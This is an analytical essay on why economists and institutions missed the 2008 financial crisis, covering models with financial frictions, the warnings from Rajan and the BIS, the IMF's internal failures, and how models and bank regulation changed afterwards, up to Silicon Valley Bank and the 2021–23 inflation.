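Most of the improvement came from the newer data. Adding the accelerator and the older spread figures lowered the forecast by half a point, and adding the latest figures lowered it by another 1.3 points. The model without frictions was also at a slight disadvantage because it did not get the latest Fed rate. Still, it has no equation in which a credit spread could appear, so its users could not have used the most informative number available. Del Negro and Schorfheide ran the test after the crisis, when they knew what to look for, but economists had published every part of the model with frictions before 2008.

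In calm years, the model without frictions was more accurate. It was also more accurate on average over roughly two decades of year-ahead forecasts of output and inflation. An economist choosing between the two models by average accuracy would therefore have picked the one that failed in 2008.

### Choosing a model by its record

Suppose a model with a financial friction scores 0.1 points worse than its rival in a calm year and 10 points better in a crisis, and crises come in 2 per cent of years. The friction is worth having, because averaged over all years it gains 0.2 points a year from crises and loses about 0.1 from calm years. But someone who compares scores over 24 years will reject it if those years contain no crisis, which happens 62 per cent of the time.

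The actual results are lopsided in the same way. In *Dynamic Prediction Pools*, Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide (2013) scored both models from 1992 to 2011 by the logarithm of the probability that each had given to what then happened. A forecast that gave the outcome a 20 per cent chance loses 1.6 points, and one that gave it 1 per cent loses 4.6, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. The model without frictions did better in the mid and late 1990s, but its losses in times of financial turmoil were much larger than its gains in calm ones. Its total was −306, against −260 for the model with frictions. A single recession accounts for much of that gap, but the model with frictions had also done better in the early 2000s, after technology shares collapsed.

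One way to combine the two models is Bayesian model averaging, a standard method that weights each model by its past success. It scored −276, because it tended to put nearly all the weight on one model and then had to switch when conditions changed. Giving each model half the weight throughout did much better, scoring −260, about as well as using the model with frictions alone. The equal split also required no view about whether a crisis was coming.

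### The case for leaving things out

A model has to be small enough to use. FRB/US has 56 estimated equations, which made it too big for Chung and colleagues to calculate how uncertainty about its coefficients affected its forecasts. When they did this for their version of Smets and Wouters' model, which has 13 estimated equations, the estimated probability of interest rates hitting zero rose noticeably. The simpler model left out more of the economy, but its users could better judge how far to trust it.

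It was also hard to tell in advance which omission would matter. Caballero argues that an economy has millions of potential weak links and that the one that broke is easy to identify only afterwards. People who say they saw a crisis coming seldom mention how often they predicted one that never came. Kocherlakota thought economists were probably right to ignore the weaknesses of their models during the Great Moderation. Even after the crisis, Blanchard suspected that economists might not be able to build a single model of both normal times and financial collapse. He would keep the standard models for normal times, use separate models to detect when the financial system was becoming fragile, and regulate banks strictly enough to keep the economy well away from danger.

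This is a good defence of keeping the main model simple, but a weaker one of having no second model. A model with financial frictions was already in print, and running it alongside the main one would have taken little extra work. Del Negro and colleagues, who count themselves among the economists at fault, think the profession had some reason not to rely only on the model with frictions before the crisis, but no reason to ignore it altogether.

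## Why did institutions not act on the warnings?

Officials could have learned about the danger to banks without a model, because several well-placed people described it to them in person. At the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's 2003 Jackson Hole conference, Claudio Borio and William White of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, argued that success against inflation could hide a growing financial danger. If credit and house prices climb while inflation stays low, a central bank that watches only inflation sees no reason to raise interest rates, and the eventual fall does more damage. They wanted central banks to take credit and asset prices into account. According to the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion*, one participant in the closing discussion wondered whether some other issue might within a decade make the finer points of inflation targeting "look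 like sideshows".

### Rajan's warning and the Fed's reply

Two years later Raghuram Rajan gave a more detailed warning at the same conference. He was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in trouble and reviews the economies of all its members. *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan, 2005) began with how bankers and investment managers were paid. Bankers in the 1950s and 1960s earned mostly fixed salaries, so they had little to gain from taking risks. Investment managers had since taken over much of the bankers' business, and their pay depended on returns, especially compared with those of their rivals. This gave them a reason to take risks that investors couldn't see. The easiest to hide were tail risks, which usually bring in steady income but occasionally cause a severe loss.

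Suppose a trader sells insurance against an event that happens one year in 25. The trader collects 3 a year and pays 100 if the event happens, which loses 1 a year on average. But there is about a two in three chance of no payout in ten years, so the trader can look skilled and draw annual bonuses for a decade.

Managers also had a reason to copy one another, because a manager who makes the same bets as everyone else won't do worse than they do. Banks sold their simplest loans to other investors but often kept the most volatile part of the risk, and they needed active markets to hedge it. In a crisis, lenders might doubt the banks just when everyone else needed to borrow from them. Rajan thought this might have created "a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown". One possible remedy was to make managers invest some of their own wealth in the assets they managed.

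Donald Kohn, a governor of the Fed, replied the same day in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn, 2005). He accepted that some investors were taking more risk but doubted that the system as a whole was more dangerous. He pointed to the twenty years of the Great Moderation. Between 2001 and 2003 share prices had collapsed and defaults had risen, yet banks had kept lending. Japan, which had suffered most from financial trouble in the previous fifteen years, still relied on the traditional banks that Rajan seemed to prefer. Kohn also noted that option prices implied calm markets ahead, and he expected firms to protect their reputations by restraining managers who took foolish risks.

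Kohn's reply is valuable evidence because he wrote it before anyone knew the outcome. He reasoned from the record, which was calm, but part of his argument was circular. Rajan had complained that markets might be underpricing rare risks, and Kohn answered by citing market prices. The 2001 episode was also a poor guide to a banking crisis, as Rajan explained in the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2020). A pension fund whose shares lose value has years to make up the loss, but a firm that relies on short-term loans defaults as soon as its lenders refuse to renew them.

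Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary who was in the audience, called Rajan "misguided", and the Wall Street Journal later reported that critics had treated him as an "antimarket Luddite", according to Salon (2009). The conference was a poor setting for a warning because it was a tribute to Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire as chairman of the Fed. George Kahn of the Kansas City Fed reported that participants were "universal in their praise". In the Minneapolis Fed's *Interview with Raghuram Rajan* (2009), Rajan put more weight on a general belief that private firms could look after themselves and that the Fed could clean up if they failed. He also admitted that he had not expected anything as bad as what happened.

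### What the IMF did with its own economist's warning

The IMF posted the speech on its website but did not change its work. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, is the fullest account of why. The office operates independently of IMF management. Its evaluators read public and internal documents, mainly from 2004 to 2007, and interviewed staff, board members and officials from member countries.

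They found that the IMF had identified many of the risks in its *Global Financial Stability Report*, which mentioned complacent investors, complex securities and the danger that markets could dry up. But the *World Economic Outlook*, which a different department produced, was better known and more optimistic, and it set the tone for public statements. In a survey, almost half the respondents from the departments that advise individual countries said they seldom or never used the stability report.

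Staff most often told the evaluators that colleagues had not responded to Rajan because they saw financial markets as stable and therefore thought the risk improbable. Some thought other departments had resented him for taking the lead on their subject. The evaluators concluded that nobody was clearly responsible for following up.

Staff also described reasons to keep quiet. Several senior people said that strong dissent could "ruin one's career", and others felt they could not be frank with the IMF's largest shareholders because "you're owned by these governments". Those who worked on the United States reported no open pressure to change their conclusions, so any restraint was mostly self-imposed. The interviews took place after the crisis, when economists who had missed it had a reason to remember being afraid to speak. But a survey one department ran in October 2009 supports these accounts.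 Just under half of its economists agreed that their ideas and opinions were "considered and listened to".

A comparison between countries is stronger evidence than these recollections. In 2001 the IMF began a regular Vulnerability Exercise to identify emerging economies at risk of a crisis. Using data from September 2007, it gave a medium or high vulnerability rating to every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF programme. But the exercise excluded advanced economies, although some senior staff and board members had proposed including them as early as 2003. Some senior staff told the evaluators that it would have been uncomfortable to inform the governments concerned. In 2009 the IMF created a version for advanced economies and tried it on data available in 2006. It flagged the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland. Its designers knew by then what to look for, so this doesn't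 prove that an earlier version would have worked, but it does suggest that the IMF lost a good chance to find the danger by excluding advanced economies.

Iceland shows that a country's size was not the only reason for leniency. Its banks grew from about 100 per cent of the country's annual output in 2003 to almost 1,000 per cent. In 2007 an IMF board member said Iceland was working like a hedge fund, borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets. That year's staff report still called Iceland's prospects "enviable". After finishing the report, the IMF left Iceland without a mission chief, the official who leads its reviews, for about six months.

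The evaluators blamed much of the failure on groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to leave its basic assumptions unexamined. Most of the IMF's staff were macroeconomists with similar views. In a formal response, the staff objected that groupthink was "as much a description as an explanation". They pointed out that most financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, had also missed the crisis. They added that the people the evaluators praised for foresight were largely macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities. This is a good reply to the idea that hiring different people would have been enough, but it does less to explain why the IMF ignored the dissenters it already had.

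The staff also blamed a lack of data, especially on risks that banks kept off their balance sheets. But in April 2008 the IMF estimated, without any additional data, that financial losses could reach about $1 trillion. The evaluation warrants some caution because William White, whose warnings it commends, was on the panel that advised the evaluators.

### Nobody's job

When Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics in November 2008, she asked why nobody had noticed that the financial crisis was coming. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, held a forum to discuss her question, and Besley and Hennessy (2009) summarized the discussion in a letter to her, *The Global Financial Crisis*. The letter's best-known phrase, "a failure of the collective imagination", doesn't fit well with its earlier statement that many people had foreseen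 the crisis, though not its timing or exact form.

Their point about responsibility is more useful. Each authority seemed to be doing its own job well, but the danger lay in the connections between their areas, "over which no single authority had jurisdiction". One major British bank reputedly employed 4,000 risk managers, but they mostly assessed separate pieces of its business. In a second letter, from 2010, Besley and Hennessy described how the gap arose in government. The Bank of England had concentrated on interest rates and cut back its work on financial stability. The Financial Services Authority had spent much of the decade on how firms conducted their business. The Treasury was supposed to bring everything together but did not.

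The first letter summarizes one discussion among invited experts, several of them from the institutions in question. Samuel Brittan of the Financial Times, who was listed as a participant, publicly dissociated himself from it in *Economists Shuffle the Deckchairs* (Brittan, 2009). The Progressive Economics Forum's *A Better Letter to the Queen* (2009) blamed a profession that had grown arrogant and narrow. Neither reply disputes that the British authorities had divided the work among themselves.

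Rajan recalled in the Yale interview that, during the coffee break after his Jackson Hole talk, two people from the private sector told two powerful American central bankers, "You guys have to stop us." The central bankers replied that the firms could take care of it. Around the end of 2006, Rajan asked a conference of risk managers whether they were worried, and nobody answered. One of them later told him that anybody who had been worried had been fired.

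These are one man's memories of events at least 14 years earlier, but they match other evidence about who was relying on whom. The IMF largely accepted the American authorities' assessment of American banks, partly because it assumed they had better information. Kohn said the Fed's approach rested on the belief that private parties were generally effective at protecting themselves. The banks relied on their risk managers. If those managers had an incentive to keep quiet, the agreement among the banks, the Fed and the IMF should count as only one opinion.

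### What the Fed's transcripts show

The Fed publishes transcripts of its interest-rate committee's meetings about five years after they take place. The transcripts are better evidence than later interviews because they show what officials said at the time, not what they remember. The sociologists Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz used them in *Seeing Like the Fed* (2017) to study how the committee interpreted the news. They found that members tended to put uncomfortable facts in a favourable light and to treat anomalies as normal. An earlier version of the study found that even in December 2007 members showed little recognition of a serious financial crisis, according to Economic Sociology's *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014).

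In a talk about this research, Fligstein traced the problem to macroeconomic theory, the committee's main framework for understanding the economy. Members discussed housing, risky mortgages and the securities that banks made from them, but the theory largely left out banks' balance sheets and made it difficult to connect these topics.

We can't tell from the transcripts how the committee would have behaved with a different framework. Its job was to set interest rates, so its members would have talked mostly about inflation and output regardless. But the Fed's public documents also contain little about the financial system as a whole. In 1998 the Fed had dealt with a small version of the problem when it organised a rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose failure threatened many banks at once. VoxEU reported a search of 14,253 Fed documents from 1998 to 2008 that found only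 12 references to the case.

### The crisis that economists did expect

Before 2008, many prominent economists were worried about a different crisis from the one that came, as Tooze (2018) describes in *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis*. The United States was importing far more than it exported, and Asian governments were lending it much of the difference by buying its debt. If they suddenly sold, the dollar would fall and American interest rates would jump, perhaps causing a deep recession. The 2005 conference gave this subject its own session, "Current Account Imbalances: How Will They End?" (Kansas City Fed, *The Greenspan Era*).

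China did not sell, and when the panic came, investors everywhere wanted American government debt and the dollar rose. The actual crisis was a run on banks on both sides of the North Atlantic, and economists could not have seen it in the figures they were watching. Suppose a European bank borrows $100 billion from American investors and uses it to buy $100 billion of American mortgage securities. The money leaves the United States and comes straight back, so net lending between the two continents is zero. But the bank now owes money its lenders can soon demand back, and it owns securities it may be unable to sell.

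The IMF evaluation supports Tooze's argument that the expected crisis drew attention away from the real one. In 2006 and 2007 the IMF held talks on trade imbalances with China, the euro area, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United States. It wanted to hold a second consultation on the financial sector, but the countries concerned did not give it enough support. In 2007 the IMF adopted new rules that directed its staff towards exchange rates, which delayed several country reviews during the most critical period. Even when staff included a global shock in their assessments of advanced countries' financial systems, the shock was a collapse of the dollar.

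The dollar scenario could also have led the IMF to examine the banks. For the 2006 consultation, a team of its financial experts wrote a background paper on the possible effects of a disorderly adjustment. They described how falling house prices could cause losses on mortgage securities, and how those losses could spread between institutions that did not know who held the risk. The analysis was right, but it was part of the IMF's work on a different crisis from the one that came, and nobody followed up on it.

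Tooze partly defends the economists who worried about the dollar. Their warnings may have helped to prevent the sale of dollar assets they feared from China, since Hank Paulson, the American Treasury secretary, worked hard to reassure the Chinese. If so, the economists were not necessarily wrong just because no dollar crisis occurred.

### The same causes in other disasters

The sociologist Barry Turner found similar patterns in official British accident inquiries, which he studied in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He described an incubation period in which warning signs build up unnoticed because they conflict with what people believe or because nobody puts them together. He also found that a well-understood problem could act as a decoy. Before a heap of coal waste slid onto a school in the Welsh village of Aberfan in 1966, local people rightly feared the heap, but they thought the danger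 came mainly from the tipping of very fine waste. That narrower problem held their attention, much as the dollar did at the IMF.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) gives less support to the idea that people kept quiet to protect their careers. Engineers on the Space Shuttle repeatedly found damage to the O-rings after flights. Each time they analysed it and judged it acceptable, and the shuttle flew again, until damage that had once been alarming became normal. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters argued against flying in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the most senior officials at NASA never heard about the argument. Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the rules, and she rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to the schedule.

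Divided responsibility and the habit of explaining away bad signs therefore recur outside economics. But Turner and Vaughan cannot show how much these faults raise the risk, because both started from disasters, and many organisations with the same faults may never have an accident.

### Was the failure one of economics, and could anyone have known?

Ben Bernanke, still the Fed's chairman, gave a different account in a speech at Princeton in September 2010. He distinguished economic science (theories and evidence), economic engineering (designing things like regulations and risk-management systems) and economic management (running them). In his view the crisis was mainly a failure of engineering and management. He conceded that the standard models had not predicted it and could not easily include financial instability, but he thought they remained useful for the ordinary conditions they were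 built for.

Bernanke had a stake in this conclusion, both as an economist and as chairman of the committee in the transcripts, but the record partly supports him. Economists had published the theory of bank runs and a model of the financial accelerator long before 2007, and Rajan's argument about pay used ordinary economics. The IMF's failure to follow up and the gaps between British regulators were faults of design and management. The study of the Fed is the best evidence against cleanly separating such faults from faults in economics. If officials interpret each month's news through the profession's standard model, whatever the model leaves out will affect their management too.

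Others hold that no institution could have done much better because crises are unpredictable. The IMF evaluators agreed that nobody can reliably predict a crisis or what will trigger it, so they asked only whether the IMF had noticed the growing weaknesses. This standard is lower, but investigators who apply it can still overlook the warnings that turned out to be wrong. Suppose an institution receives 50 warnings of separate disasters, each with a 2 per cent chance of being right. On average, one disaster happens. Investigators then find a clear warning that the institution ignored, and they have no reason to look for the other 49.

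Most of the evidence about 2008 is weak because the evaluators listed analysts who had been right about housing or finance without counting how often similar warnings had been wrong. Borio did better in 2002, when he and Philip Lowe tested whether booms in credit and asset prices had come before past banking crises in many countries. They counted false alarms as well as the crises their indicators predicted, which helps an official judge how seriously to take the next signal.

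The IMF listened to the warning about the dollar and still missed the financial crisis. It could have checked more of the warnings with little effort. For example, it could have added advanced economies to the Vulnerability Exercise without being confident that Rajan was right.

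## How were the models revised after 2008, and did it work?

Within three years of Lehman's failure, economists had put banks into the standard DSGE model, partly because the old models could not describe what the Fed was doing. It had started lending directly in private credit markets and buying mortgage securities, and its assets grew from about $800 billion in August 2007 to more than $2 trillion. In a model where private lending always works smoothly, there is no problem for such a policy to fix. Gertler and Karadi (2011), in *A model of unconventional monetary policy*, built a model in which private lending can be disrupted and this kind of policy can help.

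### A limit on what banks can borrow

Gertler and Karadi took a model much like that of Smets and Wouters and added bankers, who collect deposits from households and lend to firms. To make a bank's capital matter, they gave every banker a chance to cheat. A banker can take a fraction λ of the bank's assets, after which the depositors close the bank and recover the rest. Depositors know this, so they lend only as long as the banker would lose at least as much by cheating as he would gain:

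value of the bank to its banker ≥ λ × assets

Gertler and Karadi set λ at 0.381. In a bank with capital of 1 and assets of 4, the banker could run off with 1.52, so the bank has to be worth at least 1.52 to him as a going concern. That value depends on the bank's capital and on the profit he expects from lending. When the condition binds, it fixes the bank's leverage, φ:

assets = φ × capital, where φ = η ÷ (λ − ν)

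Here η is what an extra unit of capital is worth to the banker, and ν is what an extra unit of assets is worth if capital stays the same. When lending becomes more profitable, the banker has more to lose, and depositors tolerate higher leverage. The limit on leverage comes from the depositors' caution, not from a regulator.

In the main experiment, the economy's machines and buildings suddenly lose 5 per cent of their quality. At leverage of 4, the direct loss would be about 20 per cent of the banks' capital. But the banks then have to sell assets, which lowers the price, and they lose more than 50 per cent of their capital. Credit becomes expensive and firms stop investing. Output drops by about 3 per cent at first and later by about 6 per cent, and takes roughly five years to recover. Without the borrowing limit, the same shock causes only a modest fall in output, and investment rises as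 firms replace what they lost.

Gertler and Karadi chose the size of the shock to produce a recession like the real one, so the depth of the slump is weak evidence for the model. Comparing the versions with and without the borrowing limit is more informative, because both receive the same shock. Gertler and Karadi also tried a version in which investors spend a year expecting a loss that never happens. Output still fell nearly twice as far as it did without the borrowing limit, so in this model the expectation of a loss can be enough to cause a crisis.

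The model leaves out much of what happened in 2008. Investment banks had leverage of 25 to 30 and commercial banks 15 to 20, but the model has only one sector, so Gertler and Karadi used 4 as a rough average for the whole economy. They noted that they had in effect assumed the normal level of leverage, and so could not explain how banks had become so fragile. Deposits in the model are riskless, which rules out a run. The banks are also at their borrowing limit even in normal times, which suits a linear approximation but means that even a small loss makes a bank cut its lending.

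### Calm and crisis in one model

In 2014, Brunnermeier and Sannikov made a larger change in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*. They dropped the assumption that the economy drifts steadily back to normal after a shock and worked out how it behaves at any distance from normal.

In their model, experts borrow to buy machines and use them better than households do. Suppose an expert's business normally earns 2 a year and pays all of it to its owner. A loss of 1 cuts the payout to 1 and leaves the business's capital unchanged. A loss of 4 wipes out the payout and takes 2 from its capital, so the expert has to sell machines to reduce the risk. When many experts sell at once, some machines go to households, who won't pay as much because they produce less with them. The lower price then hurts the experts who have not sold.

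This economy absorbs ordinary shocks without amplifying them when it is near its normal state, but it amplifies even small shocks when it is far from that state. Good news has no matching effect, because experts respond by paying themselves more. Experts also need time to rebuild their capital, so the economy can stay depressed for a long and unpredictable time.

This helps explain why economists had thought financial frictions were unimportant. Kocherlakota had argued in 2000 that the amplification in the early models was too small to account for the data. But those models described small shocks close to the normal state, where Brunnermeier and Sannikov find no amplification.

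They also found what they call the volatility paradox. When the outside world is calm, experts borrow more, which can make the swings more violent when a crisis comes. Better ways of sharing risk can have the same effect, because experts who can hedge their individual risks take on more debt, and this leaves all of them more exposed to a shock that hits everyone. Kohn had cited twenty calm years as grounds for confidence in 2005, but in this model a long calm is a reason to check how much people have borrowed.

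Brunnermeier and Sannikov kept their model simple so that readers could see the mechanism, and did not try to match a particular country's data. A central bank could use the model to understand why banks should build up capital in good years, but not to forecast next year's output.

### How long central banks took

The New York Fed's main DSGE model included finance by March 2018, when staff presented it in *The NY Fed DSGE*. It was close to the version with financial frictions that Del Negro and Schorfheide had tested on the 2008 recession, so it still had no bank that could get into financial trouble.

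At the European Central Bank (ECB), the change took ten years. The ECB's 2008 model represented financial trouble only as a random addition to the cost of borrowing. *The New Area-Wide Model II* (Coenen, Karadi and colleagues, November 2018) described a successor with banks of the Gertler and Karadi type. One of the main aims was to estimate the effects of the ECB's large bond purchases, which standard DSGE models could not do. The old and new versions respond similarly to an ordinary change in interest rates. The new one differs mainly in including shocks that start inside the financial sector, and these turned out to matter before, during and after the crisis of 2008 and 2009.

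Most central banks have still not gone that far. In 2024, 41.2 per cent of those that answered a survey had no financial sector in their main model, according to Central Banking's *One in five main models has endogenous financial sector*. Another 20.6 per cent had one that both affects the rest of the economy and responds to it. Central Banking's *Third of key models now employ endogenous financial sector* (2026) reports that this share had risen to a third of 30 respondents by 2026. The 2024 percentages fit a total of 34 respondents, so the rise may be from seven central banks to ten, and some of it could come from a change in who answered.

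These figures overstate the neglect somewhat, because many central banks use other models alongside their main one. In 2021 only 18 per cent of respondents used a DSGE model for their key forecast, while 52 per cent used a semi-structural model, which combines some theory with relations estimated from data (Central Banking's *Nearly 40% of central banks have financial sector in main forecast model*). Most respondents' key forecasts therefore did not come directly from the type of model that academics had revised.

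### Reforms that did not wait for the models

Regulators moved faster, because most of what they did didn't require a model of the whole economy. In early 2009 the Fed and other American regulators ran a stress test on the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held about two-thirds of the country's banking assets. They specified a recession worse than most forecasters expected, with unemployment averaging 10.3 per cent in 2010, and estimated what each bank would lose over two years. In May they published the results for each bank. Losses in that scenario could reach about $600 billion, and ten of the banks had to raise about $75 billion in total.

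In the test, a bank that starts with capital of 10, earns 3 during the scenario and loses 8 ends with 5. If it needs 6 to be safe, it has to raise 1 now. Analysts still have to estimate how many loans of each kind would fail, but they don't have to explain what caused the recession. The panic had been so hard to stop because lenders could not tell sound banks from weak ones, and the test helped with that too. Publishing a bank's shortfall might have caused a run on it if the government had not promised to supply the capital that private investors would not.

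The Fed made its reviews annual from 2011, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made stress tests a legal requirement. But the tests leave out the feedback that economists had just added to their models. The Fed fixes the scenario in advance and assumes that banks stay the same size throughout, so no bank sells assets in a hurry or stops lending. One bank's losses therefore cannot depress prices for the others or deepen the recession.

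Governments also made specific bodies responsible for watching the whole financial system. The United States created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010, the European Union set up the European Systemic Risk Board, and the Bank of England got a Financial Policy Committee. This directly addressed the divided responsibilities that Besley and Hennessy had described to the Queen, and it required no new economic theory.

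Data on lenders other than banks improved too. American money market funds had to report their holdings every month from 2010, and large hedge funds began filing confidential reports in 2012. But the rules still left some firms out. Archegos Capital Management didn't have to file the hedge fund reports because it invested one family's fortune. It borrowed heavily from several banks, which lost more than $10 billion when it collapsed in March 2021.

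The simplest reform, requiring banks to hold more capital, probably did the most to limit amplification. Under the international agreement Basel III, regulators raised the minimum for the best-quality capital from 2 to 4.5 per cent of assets weighted by risk, and added a buffer of 2.5 per cent. A bank with more capital can take a bigger loss before it has to sell anything, whatever caused the loss, so capital is a useful defence even against mechanisms nobody has thought of.

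Theory offered more guidance on timing. Brunnermeier and Sannikov warn that a badly designed capital requirement restricts banks in a downturn, when they should keep lending, and does little to restrain them in good times. They favour rules that make banks keep more of their earnings in good years and then relax in bad ones. Regulators agreed on a buffer of this kind in 2010 as part of Basel III, but the United States still had its own set at zero at the end of 2025.

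### Extension or replacement?

Many mainstream economists see leaving banks out of their models as an omission they have now corrected. Gertler and Karadi's model supports this view, because it adds banks without discarding any of the conventional model, and removing the banks gives the conventional model again.

Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt (2018), in *On DSGE Models*, defend the framework on practical grounds. A change in policy has several effects at once, and somebody has to judge which is strongest. When a central bank buys bonds, for instance, it may make loans cheaper, which encourages spending, but it may also weaken the currency, which makes imports more expensive and leaves households less to spend on other things. The user of a DSGE model has to write down how strong each effect is, so a critic can find the disputed assumption and change it.

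Joseph Stiglitz thinks the framework itself is at fault. In *Where Modern Macroeconomics Went Wrong*, Stiglitz (2017) compares the additions to the circles that Ptolemy's followers kept adding to the planets' paths so that the Earth could stay at the centre of the universe. In his view, each new friction makes a DSGE model harder to interpret, and with so many adjustable numbers, fitting it to data becomes mere curve-fitting. He also argues that the basic picture of households and firms remains wrong because it neglects most of what economists have learned about imperfect information and actual behaviour. Some defenders reply that the models were never meant for a once-in-a-century crisis. Stiglitz likens this to a doctor telling a seriously ill patient that he only treats colds.

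Stiglitz would also judge models mainly on how well they explain deep downturns, since it hardly matters whether growth next year is 3.1 or 3.2 per cent. He quotes the economist Anton Korinek, who points out that a good model of crises may do badly on the usual tests, which compare how much output and other quantities vary on average. Adding banks to the models doesn't change these tests, so they still favour models that do well in calm years.

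Some of the disagreement is about labels. Stiglitz contrasts DSGE models with a rival tradition that includes Bernanke and Gertler, Kiyotaki and Moore, and his own work with Bruce Greenwald. But the DSGE models with finance build directly on Bernanke and Gertler and on Kiyotaki and Moore. He also objects to linear approximations, though he acknowledges in a footnote that newer methods avoid them. Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, for example, does not use them.

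Caballero's objection to rational expectations is harder to answer by adding parts to the models. Both new models keep that assumption, so nobody in them is confused, no matter how many banks a modeller adds.

There is also a case for keeping DSGE models but ending their dominance. Americans saved a shrinking share of their income from the 1980s until shortly before the crisis, probably because credit kept getting easier. A DSGE model would have needed a financial sector to explain this decline, but the field's conventions allowed economists to leave it unexplained. Economists who estimated looser models directly from the data would have found the decline harder to ignore and might have looked for its cause.

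So extending the models worked for the channel that had just caused a disaster. It is less clear whether an extended model would help with a different channel, but two surprises in the following years give some evidence.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023. It had about $209 billion in assets, much of it in long-term government and mortgage bonds bought when interest rates were very low. Hardly any of these bonds were likely to default. But a ten-year bond paying 1.5 per cent a year loses about a fifth of its value if market rates rise to 4 per cent, because buyers can get a better return elsewhere. At the end of 2022 the bank had unrealised losses of about $15 billion on the bonds it planned to keep, and its total capital was about $16 billion.

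Accounting rules let the bank value those bonds at roughly what it had paid, so the losses would reduce its official capital only if it had to sell. About 94 per cent of its deposits were above the deposit insurance limit, and many belonged to companies that shared the same investors. On 8 March the bank announced a loss on some bonds it had sold and a plan to raise capital. The next day customers used their phones to withdraw $42 billion, and by the following morning they had asked for another $100 billion. Diamond and Dybvig had described this kind of run forty years earlier.

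The Fed's stress test would not have caught Silicon Valley Bank's exposure to rising interest rates. A law passed in 2018 and the rules that followed had loosened the requirements for banks of its size, and the bank had grown so quickly that its first test was not due until 2024. If the Fed had tested it in 2022, the severe scenario would have combined a deep recession with short-term interest rates near zero. Lower rates make existing bonds more valuable, so the bank's bond holdings, its largest danger, would have improved its result. In the 2023 scenario, rates also fell almost to zero.

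In the mid-2010s the Fed had sometimes included rising interest rates in a milder scenario that it ran alongside the severe one, but it dropped the milder scenario after the 2018 law reduced the number required. According to the review the Fed published in April 2023, supervisors had also found weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk but had been slow to make it fix them. In 2022 the bank had changed the assumptions in its own risk model, which made its exposure to rising rates look smaller.

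Including Gertler and Karadi's banks in its forecasting model would not have helped a central bank, because those banks are all alike and their deposits are always safe. The model therefore cannot represent one bank with unusually nervous customers. The gap in the stress tests was easier to fix. In 2024 the Fed ran an additional exercise that included rising interest rates and a sudden increase in what banks had to pay for deposits, though the results did not affect any bank's capital requirement.

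The American economy kept growing in 2023, and the largest banks gained deposits from smaller ones. Higher capital requirements contributed to this. But within days of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, the government had guaranteed all deposits there and at another failed bank, and the Fed was lending against bonds at their face value. Because the rescue was so large, nobody can say how well the reformed system would have coped without it.

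### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Central banks raised interest rates because inflation, which they had modelled for decades, had risen much more than they expected. In November 2021 the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at about 5 per cent in April 2022. It was 9 per cent that April and reached 11.1 per cent in October. In December 2021 the ECB forecast average inflation of 3.2 per cent for 2022, but it was 8.4 per cent.

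Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 explains part of these errors, since no economic model could have predicted it. But Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* explains that the Bank also underestimated the effect of the energy shock, probably because it relied too heavily on inflation expectations staying anchored. Expectations are anchored when people are confident that inflation will soon return to 2 per cent, in which case a jump in gas bills raises prices once and the effect fades. If people lose that confidence, workers ask for higher pay, firms raise prices to cover it, and inflation lasts longer.

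The ECB's revised model could represent this. Coenen and colleagues had allowed people's beliefs about the central bank's inflation goal to drift, and in 2018, three years before anybody needed this channel, they simulated what would happen if those beliefs moved away from the goal. But a forecaster still had to decide whether the channel was operating, and the low and stable inflation of the previous decades provided little evidence for judging that. The surprise had little to do with banks, which economists had worked hardest to add to their models since 2008.

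In July 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke to lead an independent review of its forecasting, which it published on 12 April 2024 (Bank of England, 2024). Bernanke found that other central banks had made comparable errors, so the Bank's forecasters had not been unusually bad. He was more critical of the tools that staff used to produce the forecast, which had the most serious problems, as The Independent's *Bank of England staff use ‘out-of-date’ software to make economic forecasts* reported. Some key software was out of date, and the Bank had spent too little on maintaining its models.

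The Bank of England's main model, COMPASS, had "significant shortcomings". It is a DSGE model that the Bank brought into use after the financial crisis, yet its core had no banks and no energy sector. Staff estimated the effects of banks and energy with other models and adjusted the forecast by hand. *The Bernanke Review into the Bank of England's forecast process*, a collection of responses from people who follow the Bank, quotes Bernanke as recommending "replacing or, at a minimum, thoroughly revamping" COMPASS. In its *Response forecasting for monetary policy making and communication*, the Bank said it would consider both a redeveloped COMPASS and a new semi-structural model, and that it wanted staff to be able to draw on several models more easily.

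Another of Bernanke's recommendations may do more to expose missing mechanisms. He wanted staff to point out and explain their significant forecast errors, especially those not caused by unexpected changes in the forecast's assumptions, such as energy prices. These errors are the most likely to come from the model itself. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), published on 23 January, follows this advice. A regular report of this kind gives someone a reason to investigate an error before it becomes a crisis. The IMF lacked such a reason when Rajan gave his warning.

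### Loosening the rules

By then regulators had begun to relax some of the protections they had built after 2008. In April 2025 the Fed proposed averaging each bank's stress-test results over two years, so that its capital requirement would change less from year to year. All 22 banks stayed above their minimum capital levels in that year's test, which used a milder scenario than the previous year's. In November American regulators eased a separate rule that limits the largest banks' total leverage. They expected this to reduce the capital required at those banks' main subsidiaries by more than $200 billion, although the requirement for each group as a whole would fall by less than 2 per cent on average. In December the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for the capital that British banks need from 14 to 13 per cent of risk-weighted assets.

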